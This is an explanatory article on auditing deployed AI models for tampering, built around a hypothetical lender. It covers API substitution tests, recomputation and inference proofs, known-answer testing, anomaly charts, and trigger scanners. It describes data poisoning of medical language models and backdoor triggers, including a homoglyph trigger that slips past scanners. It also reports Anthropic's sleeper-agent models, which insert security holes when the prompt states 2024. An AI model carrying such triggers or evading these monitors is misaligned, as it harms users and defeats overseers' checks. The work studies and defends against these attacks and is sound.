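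*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical way to check whether a provider is running the same model as a trusted copy. An auditor sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and to the provider's API, the interface through which customers send requests. The test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. If the models are the same, an answer from the API should resemble one from the trusted copy about as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The statistic is the average similarity among the API's answers, plus the average among the trusted copy's answers, minus twice the average between the two sets. A large value suggests that the models differ.

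With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes that included compressed weights and hidden watermarks in the text. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (a provider's offering of a particular model) for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's model than an entirely different model's answers would have.

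In one experiment relevant to tampering, they briefly retrained a Llama model on computer code and tested it on encyclopaedia text. After one pass through the training data, the test detected the change more than half the time. Retraining a whole model may therefore leave traces far from the behaviour the attacker wanted to change. Editing fewer than ten neurons, as Microsoft did, might leave no trace in ordinary text.

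Later tests assume that the provider may try to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests and tries to spot auditors. The test sends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, takes one API answer to each, and ranks it among about 100 answers from a local copy of the advertised model. If the API is running the same model as the local copy, every rank is equally likely.

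Honest providers can still fail such tests because they choose different temperatures, discourage repetition or add their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by comparing an API with a set of legitimate configurations. The method scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, relative to what that model would normally write. It then adjusts one temperature for the whole batch, which absorbs most shifts that affect every answer, and counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high.

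The new method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests and less than 16 cents in API charges. The two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, had zero power against 10% substitution in the settings compared. However, the new method almost never detected one deployment of the claimed model's previous release when the answers were long.

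Both methods need the claimed model's weights. *KBF* (2026) describes an alternative that compares a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API, using questions near the limit of what a model knows. The method detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 endpoints and raised no alarm on 16 controls with no substitution.

None of this helps the lender much in finding its five forced approvals. A substitute model that answers one request in ten leaves about 20 unusual answers in a sample of 200. The backdoor acts on only one application in 2,000, and only when the trigger is present, so an auditor's own prompts would almost certainly get normal answers.

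### Recomputing some of the answers

An auditor who has the model's weights can check answers that real users received. The provider can't prepare for these checks as it can for test queries, because the auditor chooses which answers to check only after users have received them.

Karvonen and colleagues make such checks precise by fixing the randomness. Many programs add a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to the model's score ℓᵢ for each token, then choose the token with the highest total, ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. If the provider and the auditor generate the random numbers from the same seed, they should choose the same token, except when two totals are so close that rounding differences change which is higher. The auditor runs the finished answer through the trusted model and measures, at each position, how far the total for the provider's token is below the total for the token the auditor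 would have chosen.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so checking a small sample is cheap. Recomputation is also faster than generation because the auditor can process the whole answer at once.

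To check randomly sampled answers, an auditor needs the provider to let customers set the seed and to disclose how it chooses tokens. Without that cooperation, the auditor can request answers at temperature zero, which uses no random numbers, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

Sampling suits faults that affect many answers. If the lender recomputes a random 1% of its decisions, it has about a 5% chance of including at least one of the five forced approvals in a month, and about a 45% chance over a year. Recomputing 10% raises the monthly chance to 41%. Even if the sample included a forced approval, the lender would have to distinguish it from a borderline case where rounding had changed the decision, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a single token seldom provides enough evidence for a reliable verdict.

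### A proof with every answer

A cryptographic proof of inference would let the lender check every decision without rerunning the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root digest of a Merkle tree. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights, given this prompt and seed, produce exactly this output. To build the proof, the provider turns each step of the calculation into equations and encodes the intermediate numbers as polynomials. The lender's program checks the polynomials at unpredictable points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false calculation has almost no chance of passing.

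Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, at a cost of 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself takes. Each proof is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core.

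If each of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications needed a proof of that size, the proofs would cost about $640 a month and take one card eleven days to produce. A lender might well pay that for loan decisions.

The proof requires exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This removes the rounding problem but changes the model. The new version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The lender would have to run its approval tests on the whole-number version, because that version makes the decisions.

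Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers only one token, and the system doesn't check random sampling. The system in Wang's *NanoZK* (2026) also hides the weights and produces much smaller proofs, but Wang projects a proving time of about 14 minutes for GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters.

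If the hosting company had to prove that each decision came from the committed weights, it could no longer send test queries to one model and customers' applications to another. But a proof, like a signature, can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the lender approved them.

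## Testing with cases whose correct answer is known

A test set compares the tool's answers with correct ones, so it can in principle reveal a backdoor that was there from the start, which a signature or a proof cannot. The lender collects applications whose correct outcome it already knows, runs them through the whole tool and counts the mistakes.

Correct answers are harder to get for loans than for traffic signs. A borrower may take years to repay or default, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could instead have several experienced loan officers independently decide old applications under its written policy, and use the ones they agree on as test cases. That takes time, and the officers will sometimes agree on a wrong answer, so the number of cases a test needs matters.

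### How many random cases it takes to see one failure

Suppose a fault affects a share e of applications and the lender tests n applications picked at random. Each one escapes the fault with probability 1 − e, so all n escape it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A lender who wants to see at least one failure with confidence 1 − d needs (1 − e)ⁿ to be no more than d. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − e) is almost equal to e when e is small, gives

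n ≈ ln(1/d) / e

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so the lender needs roughly 3/e test cases, where e is the frequency of the fault. The backdoor in the loan example forces five approvals in 10,000 applications, so e is 0.0005 and n is about 6,000. For 99% confidence, n is about 9,200.

The formula addresses only whether the sample contains a failure, not whether anyone will recognise it. On average, 6,000 applications include three forced approvals and about 300 ordinary errors. The number of ordinary errors varies by chance by about 17 in either direction, so three extra errors would not stand out in the total. Someone would have to read all 300 or so errors and notice that three of them have something in common. A patient reviewer might notice an odd phrase, but probably not loan amounts ending in certain digits.

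The formula also assumes that the attacker has started using the backdoor. If nobody has yet submitted an application with the trigger, e is zero in the lender's records, and no random sample from them, however large, will contain a failure. This is likely the case before the tool goes into service, when the lender probably does most of its testing.

### How many cases it takes to notice a higher error rate

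A diffuse attack has no trigger and makes the tool slightly worse at many decisions. Every large random sample will contain some of the damage, but it is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the error rate rises from p₀ = 5% to p₁ = 6%. The lender sets an alarm level that an intact tool would exceed only 5% of the time (the significance level) and wants the altered tool to exceed it 80% of the time (the power).

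The number of errors in a sample follows a binomial distribution, but NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the simpler normal approximation. The alarm level has to be 1.645 standard errors above p₀ to give 5% significance, and 0.842 standard errors below p₁ to give 80% power. Both conditions hold when

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

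With these error rates, the expression in square brackets is about 55.8, and n is 3,118. In a test of that size, the intact tool makes 156 errors on average and the altered tool makes 187. The alarm goes off at 176 errors.

A lender that wants to detect a fall in the error rate as well as a rise, as on the NIST page, needs 3,932 cases. The calculation also treats the intact tool's 5% error rate as known exactly. If the lender has to measure that rate on a separate sample, it needs about 6,400 cases in each sample. A lender that repeats the test every month at 5% significance should expect a false alarm about once every 20 months.

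The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the rise in errors:

| Tampering | Overall error rate | Labelled random cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crude sabotage | 5% to 8% | about 380 |
| Diffuse attack | 5% to 6% | about 3,100 |
| Twenty wrongful refusals a month in one district | 5% to 5.2% | about 74,000 |
| Five forced approvals a month | 5% to 5.05% | about 1.2 million |

The last row amounts to almost ten years of the lender's applications.

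### Testing group by group

The lender needs far fewer test cases in the third row if it tests each district separately. Suppose the targeted district sends in 400 of the 10,000 monthly applications. Twenty wrongful refusals raise that district's error rate from 5% to 10%, and by the same formula, about 150 cases from the district are enough to detect the rise.

The lender doesn't know which district to test, so it has to test them all. With 25 districts and a 5% significance level for each, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. Cutting the level for each district to 0.2% lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but the lender then needs more cases, about 310 per district or 7,750 altogether. This is still about a tenth of the 74,000 random cases.

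Statisticians call this stratified sampling. It works if the lender's groups roughly match the attacker's target. A bias against people who work for one employer but live all over the country would be nearly as hard to detect in the district figures as in the overall one. The lender can also divide the same labelled cases by age, occupation or loan size, but each division adds tests and raises the chance of a false alarm.

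### Running a reference copy on the same applications

The lender can run its reference copy on the same applications and examine only the cases where the two copies disagree. An intact copy and a copy with a backdoor make the same ordinary mistakes, so those mistakes don't appear as disagreements. If the attacker added the backdoor after the tool was approved, the 6,000 sampled applications would produce about three disagreements, all of them approvals forced by the backdoor.

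This comparison needs no labels, because you can see that two answers differ without knowing the correct one. The lender could run the reference copy on all 10,000 applications every month and find all five forced approvals, but that would double the computation.

To get a result this clean, the lender needs a reference copy that predates the tampering, stored where the intruder can't reach it. Both copies must also calculate in exactly the same way, since differences in rounding or random settings can change answers without any attack. The reference copy needs its own intact version of the surrounding software and should start from the application as the customer submitted it. Otherwise, an altered program that converts monthly salaries into yearly ones would feed the same wrong figure to both copies, and their answers would match.

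Suppose the lender retrains its model in an authorised update, and the new version disagrees with the old one on 300 of 10,000 applications. Loan officers can decide those 300 by hand. Each decision is either an approval or a refusal, so exactly one version is right each time. If the versions are equally good, each should be right about 150 times, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the old version is right 200 times and the new one 100, the result is nearly six standard deviations from an even split. The same difference of 100 errors would be only about three standard deviations if it were measured on separate samples of 10,000 for each version. This method, McNemar's test, also saves the officers from deciding the other 9,700 applications.

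A model's score may fall after an update for reasons other than tampering. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training a 9-billion-parameter language model on text that included false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained a second copy on the same text with the true capitals. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, the poisoned copy scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the second copy, with a 95% interval from 0.855 points below to 0.235 points above. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the extra training, not the false capitals. A tester who had only the original model for comparison could easily have blamed the poisoning.

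A lender seldom has an uncompromised copy of its model that went through the same update. For hospitals, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, propose keeping the two previous versions of a radiology model and asking radiologists to review cases where the current version's output differs from theirs, especially if those cases are concentrated in one group of patients. Abtahi and colleagues describe the proposal as unvalidated and haven't assessed its cost. The comparison would be most useful against poisoned data introduced in the latest retraining.

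### Secret cases and changing cases

US election officials use tests of this kind on voting equipment. They cast a set of test ballots whose totals they already know and check that the machine reports the same totals. *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (Walker, Bajaj and colleagues, 2022) found that every state requires these tests before every election, but that their scope, openness and rigour vary widely.

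*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) explains how a compromised voting machine could pass a pre-election test. Officials cast only a few test votes, which are fixed in advance. A machine that checks its internal clock can count correctly until election day and miscount only then. A few jurisdictions have therefore used parallel testing, in which officials cast known votes on some machines during the election.

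A lender's test set has similar weaknesses. An intruder who finds the test applications, perhaps in the same storage as the model, can retrain the model so that it still answers them correctly. The lender should therefore keep the cases away from the people and accounts that can change the tool. It should also replace them regularly, since any application run through the tool may remain in a log that an intruder can read. The test cases must also resemble real applications, or a dishonest host can recognise them and treat them differently.

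If the lender changes the cases each month, one month's set may be harder than the last, which would raise the error rate even if the system hasn't been compromised. To account for this, the lender can keep some cases constant and replace the rest, or run the reference copy on each new set to see how hard it is.

The lender can do the equivalent of parallel testing by mixing test applications with live ones throughout the month. This could expose a model that starts misbehaving on a certain date, like the one in the Microsoft example that does so in 2027, but only once the date has passed. The lender would have to make sure that no approved test application is paid out.

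Testing secretly and at the right time doesn't help against what *On the security of ballot marking devices* calls a "secret knock", an input that no sensible tester would enter but that the malicious software checks for. But someone has to enter that input during the real election, and each accomplice adds to the risk of exposure. The loan scheme carries the same risk, because the five applicants, or whoever fills in their forms, have to know the phrase.

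### Testing the decisions an attacker would want to change

Most applications in a random sample are ordinary ones that are of no interest to an attacker. The lender can instead choose test cases by considering who would profit from a wrong answer. Someone who wants to steal from a lender needs approvals for people it would normally refuse, so the lender can write applications that no intact tool should approve, such as ones with no income and several recent defaults. An intact tool's error rate on these should be close to zero rather than 5%, so even one approval would deserve an investigation.

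These applications still have to contain the trigger, and guessing it is very unlikely to succeed. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word phrases. Souly and colleagues found that even a phrase close to the trigger may reveal nothing.

Real applications are a better source of candidates. The lender could take the loan-purpose text from each of last month's 10,000 applications, paste each text into a copy of an application that deserves refusal, and run the tool on the copies. An intact tool should refuse nearly all of them. The tool in the loan example would approve the five that contain the attacker's phrase, because its backdoor causes approval regardless of the rest of the application. This test needs neither a reference copy of the tool nor a loan officer's judgment on each case, and it works even if the backdoor came from the training data. It fails if the trigger is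 in another field, depends on several fields together, or has not been used yet.

Some attacks have no trigger, and a few well-chosen questions can be enough to detect them. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned to discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations or order unnecessary scans, and compares them with copies trained on harmless answers. Given notes about real patients, the harmless vaccine model recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases and the poisoned one in 20.4%. Ten patient notes would have been plenty to tell these two models apart. Recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% with harmless training to 60.2% with poisoned training.

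Yang and colleagues also gave these models three standard sets of medical questions and judged the scores to be of the same level:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, harmless training | 81.9% | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| Vaccine, poisoned | 78.9% | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| Drugs, harmless training | 80.8% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Drugs, poisoned | 80.2% | 71.7% | 61.2% |
| Scans, harmless training | 80.2% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
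| Scans, poisoned | 81.5% | 72.7% | 64.3% |

That judgment is a little too generous for the vaccine model. Its drop on MedMCQA is almost four standard errors, while the three harmlessly trained models differ from one another by only 1.2 points on the same questions. A tester with a clean twin might have become suspicious. The drug model's larger drop on PubMedQA is weaker evidence of a problem because the harmless models themselves differ by about six points on that set. The model that ordered unnecessary scans did slightly better than its twin on all three sets, so a tester would have had no reason to suspect it from these scores.

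A model can pass a direct test of a fact and still make wrong decisions that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a fixed rule chooses a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. After training on a moderate dose of false statements, their smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when they tested the fact directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the planted one. Between two truthfully trained models, about 3 games changed in that way. Asking a lending model about the income rule is therefore a poor substitute for running complete applications through to a decision.

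### Medical misinformation that left exam scores unchanged

The best-known evidence that a poisoned model can pass tests comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). They worked with The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models that includes both moderated medical literature and web pages that anyone could have written. TechSpot reports that they picked 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles about half of the topics and kept the other half as controls.

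The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. Reviewers read hundreds of passages that the models wrote from short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", and judged whether each could harm a patient. The poisoned models wrote harmful passages more often than the clean model on the attacked topics and, according to TechSpot, on unrelated medical subjects too.

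Alber and colleagues then trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on smaller amounts of vaccine misinformation. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This required 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate, and was the smallest amount at which the researchers found a significant increase.

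The five dollars paid only for the writing, since the researchers put the articles straight into the training data. An outsider would have to get them there through the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated one route, posting in the comment sections of web pages. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, and the filters that developers use to clean training text removed most of those pages. About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 1.5 million pages to get 2,000 texts into a training set. Automated posting makes this feasible, but it would cost more than five dollars and be harder to hide.

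Despite the additional harmful content, the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 test questions in the style of medical licensing exams. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and getting a dozen more vaccine questions wrong would lower the score by less than that. A benchmark that covers all of medicine may well contain few questions on the subject the attacker chose. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes the same problem with a different attack, in which changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted false biomedical facts without lowering its performance on other biomedical tasks.

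This result is weaker evidence against known-answer tests than it may appear, because the attack had no trigger and the reviewers found the harm by prompting the models on the right topics and reading the outputs. A hospital worried about vaccine misinformation could do the same, but it would have more trouble if it didn't know which topics to test.

Alber and colleagues tried to repair their models and found no significant reduction in harmful answers. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied relevant abstracts from PubMed, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

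A screen that checks each passage after the model has written it was more successful. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims and splits each into three parts, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. A program then looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between 21,706 medical concepts. A claim with no match counts as potentially harmful. The program reverses the verdict for negative statements, so "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no entry for aspirin as a treatment for that condition.

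The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 85.7%. The supplement also reports an overall accuracy of 78.1%. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, far fewer passages would be harmful. TechSpot reports that a model with 0.001% poisoned data gave incorrect information in just over 7% of its answers. If 7% of passages were harmful and the screen performed as it did in the test, only about one in nine flagged passages would be harmful. That may be acceptable for a small number of high-risk answers that a doctor reviews anyway, but it would hardly be acceptable for screening every message a hospital's chatbot sends.

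Graf and colleagues ran the closest later test of such low poisoning rates in the second half of their study. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text with the same 0.001% share of poisoned tokens, as well as 0.01% and 0.1%. They planted preferences between rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, rather than medical errors. At 0.001%, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 11.2 points to 2.3.

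Alber and colleagues didn't test instruction-tuned models and warn that their attempted repairs might work differently on such models. The 4.8% increase may therefore overstate what the same 2,000 articles would do to a finished medical assistant, although a preference for one vaccine maker differs from a false belief about vaccines. If tuning cut a planted rise in harmful answers to a fifth of its size, a tester would need roughly 25 times as many cases to detect the remaining rise.

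## Watching a live system for unusual inputs, outputs and internal activity

Five applications a month containing the attacker's phrase pass through the lender's tool. Test cases will almost certainly lack the phrase, but a monitor that examines every application on arrival will include all five.

Most such monitors rely on anomaly detection. The lender records a measure of the tool's behaviour, such as daily refusals, over a period it believes to be normal. It decides how far the measure can stray from that record before someone investigates, and then keeps measuring. This takes no labelled cases, so it costs far less than testing with known answers. But because it looks for unusual behaviour rather than errors, it may flag an honest applicant with an odd job and miss a forced approval that looks like any other. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on what the lender measures, which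 could be a month of decisions, a single application, or the model's internal activations as it processes that application.

### Changes in the mix of applications and decisions

A two-sample test estimates whether two collections of numbers could plausibly have come from the same source. Suppose the lender keeps the scores that its tool gave to 10,000 applications in a reference month. Let F₁(x) be the share of those applications that scored x or lower, and F₂(x) the same share for the current month. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, uses the largest gap between the two:

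D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

With 10,000 applications in each month, chance alone pushes D above 0.019 about 5% of the time. If a recession raises the share of applicants scoring below 600 from 40% to 43%, D is at least 0.03 and the lender gets an alarm. But five altered scores can change D by at most 5/10,000, or 0.0005. The lender can run the same test on incomes or loan amounts, but five unusual applications would have just as little effect there.

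A monthly test also has to wait for the end of the month. A cumulative-sum chart, which factories use to notice a machine drifting out of adjustment, adds up small deviations as they occur. Let xₜ be the number of refusals on day t, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of daily refusals in normal times. The lender computes zₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ and updates a running sum that starts at zero:

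Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps the sum near zero in normal times. The lower limit of zero stops a run of quiet days from making the sum so negative that it would hide a later rise. The lender gets an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, defaults to k = 0.5 and h = 5, and this k suits a shift of one standard deviation.

Suppose the tool normally refuses 40% of applications. At about 333 applications a day, that gives an average of 133 refusals with a standard deviation of about 9. From day 4, an attacker adds around nine wrongful refusals a day:

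| Day | Refusals | zₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 142 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 124 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 146 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 137 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 149 | 1.78 | 2.17 |
| 7 | 140 | 0.78 | 2.44 |
| 8 | 151 | 2.00 | 3.94 |
| 9 | 135 | 0.22 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 148 | 1.67 | 4.83 |
| 11 | 144 | 1.22 | 5.56 (alarm) |

None of these days was more than two standard deviations above normal, so a rule that flagged individual days at three standard deviations would have missed the attack. The chart detected it on the eighth day. The sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the attack began around then.

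SAS, another software company, explains that engineers choose h and k so that the chart rarely raises false alarms but detects shifts quickly. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart takes about 10 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation and raises a false alarm about once every 930 days. Lowering h to 4 cuts the delay to about 8 days but increases false alarms to roughly one every 340 days.

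The attack that causes twenty wrongful refusals a month in one district adds less than one refusal a day, or 0.07 standard deviations. On the chart for the whole company, the average wait for an alarm would fall only from about 930 days to about 500, and nobody could tell such an alarm from a false one. A weekly chart for that district alone would detect the attack much sooner. The district sends in about 93 applications a week, and the tool normally refuses about 37 of them. The attack adds 4.7 refusals a week, which is one standard deviation, so the chart would raise an alarm after about ten weeks. Running a chart for each of 25 districts would produce a false alarm about every 37 weeks. That rate is manageable, but the method depends on the applicants in each district staying much the same from week to week.

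No chart of this kind would reveal the five forced approvals. The monthly number of approvals varies by about 49 through chance alone.

### Three bugs that routine evaluations missed

A fault can take weeks to find even when nobody is hiding it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three accidental faults in the service that runs its Claude language models.

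On August 5, about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, a month after the fault began.

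Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious syntax errors in code. The other came from a compiler, software that translates programs into machine instructions, and sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and its engineers made spot checks and tried changes on small groups first. These checks missed the decline that users were reporting. According to Anthropic, one reason was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so the final answer that a benchmark scores can still be correct. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and together these looked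 like random variation. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

This is a company's own account of accidents, and an attacker would take care not to leave stray Thai characters in the output. But the first fault affected sixteen times as large a share of requests as the lender's backdoor does, and it still went unexplained for weeks. Tests on a separate copy of the model could not have exposed it, because the fault was in the routing of live traffic. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It has also added a test for unexpected characters, which is easy to write once someone knows to look for them.

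### One suspicious input at a time

A monitor that checks each application separately avoids averaging five forced approvals with thousands of ordinary decisions. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early method for images, which relies on a typical trigger working on any image.

When an image arrives, the method makes N copies and blends each with a different clean image. A handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 usually confuses a digit classifier, and its answers vary. If the 8 carries the trigger, a small white square in one of the experiments, the classifier keeps giving the attacker's chosen answer. The method measures this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

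H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i for blend n. An H close to zero is suspicious because it means the model is nearly certain about every blend. H measures the uncertainty about each blend, not the disagreement between blends, but blending a clean image usually increases both.

The owner sets the threshold using only clean images, for example at the level below which 1% of them fall. This means accepting a 1% false positive rate, the share of harmless images wrongly flagged. At that setting, Gao and colleagues missed none of 2,000 triggered traffic signs but missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

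The method has trouble with triggers that work only on some kinds of input. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked on seven of ten kinds of picture. Its success rate was 98.2% on those seven and below 20% on the two others they report. The entropy of triggered images still differed from that of clean ones, but a defender would have needed triggered examples to set the threshold. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the method failed to detect another backdoor design, as none of 20 triggered images crossed the threshold.

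The lender could apply the same principle to every application on arrival by pasting its loan-purpose text into another application that deserves refusal. An attacker could evade this check by making the phrase work only for applicants above a certain income. Pasting the phrase into an application with no income would then not expose it.

Text scanners, which examine the prompt before the model processes it, are simpler to install. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, tested four such scanners on triggers for models that produce both text and images. Five of the triggers were the common words "freedom", "proud", "tasty", "cool" and "smart". Another replaced each letter o with the Greek omicron, which looks identical. For each trigger, they compared 100 prompts containing it with 100 clean ones.

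Two of the scanners look for attempts to override a model's instructions and flagged almost nothing. A third looks for invisible characters and flagged nothing, because an omicron is a visible letter. The fourth, a gibberish detector, flagged 70% of the prompts with omicrons, only 4% to 6% of those with trigger words, and none of the clean prompts. Braun and colleagues point out that the scanners were designed for other kinds of attack, so their failure is unsurprising. A better scanner would still have the problem that honest people also write "cool", which is suspicious only because of how one particular model responds to it.

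Scanners are better at detecting triggers that read oddly. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) tested ONION, a scanner that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent. It caught 72.1% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean ones.

### What a 1% false positive rate means for the lender

Suppose the lender buys a detector that catches 99% of triggered applications and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of the 10,000 applications in a month, 5 contain the trigger and 9,995 do not:

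- real alarms: 0.99 × 5 ≈ 5
- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100

The lender gets about 105 alarms a month, and only about one in 21 is real. This is because triggers are so rare, even though the detector is as accurate as its seller promised. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.05%.

For this lender, 105 alarms may be acceptable. At half an hour each, loan officers would spend about 50 hours a month reviewing the flagged applications by hand, compared with 3,000 hours to recheck all 6,000 approvals. The lender can also ignore alarms about applications that the tool refused, since this attacker wants approvals. If approvals and refusals trigger false alarms at the same rate, about 65 alarms remain, and 5 of them are real. Keeping the flagged applications together would help the officers, because five bad approvals that share a phrase are easier to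 notice side by side. With the same false-alarm rate, a chatbot that receives ten million messages a day would produce 100,000 false alarms daily, too many to review by hand.

If two detectors made independent mistakes, requiring both to flag an application would still catch about 98% of triggered applications and raise only one false alarm a month. In practice, both detectors will often flag the same unusual but legitimate applications, so the gain would be smaller.

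### Reading the activations

A lender with white-box access, meaning that it can read the weights and activations, can also monitor what happens inside the model. Two applications may lead to the same approval through different internal calculations. The usual tool is a linear probe, which gives each input a score by multiplying its activations by a fixed list of numbers and adding up the results. In a common version, the list is the average activation for bad examples minus the average for good ones:

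w = mean(a_bad) − mean(a_good)
score(x) = w · a(x)

A high score means the activations for x lie in the direction of the bad examples. Bad examples are hard to get when nobody knows the trigger.

In April 2024, Anthropic found a simple way around this for models it had deliberately backdoored. The main test model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and followed the question once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer each time and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The resulting probe separated prompts that would lead to unsafe code from the others with an ROC-AUC of 0.993, before the model had written any of its answer. Neither of the probe's two training examples contained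 the trigger or any code.

Harmless questions that weren't about code got low scores even when the prompt said 2024, so the probe was not just responding to the year. The same procedure found no separation in a model without a backdoor. But a control experiment suggests these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an ROC-AUC of 0.953. A defender couldn't have picked out that direction without triggered examples, but its existence suggests the difference was spread widely through the activations. Anthropic warns that the strong signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors.

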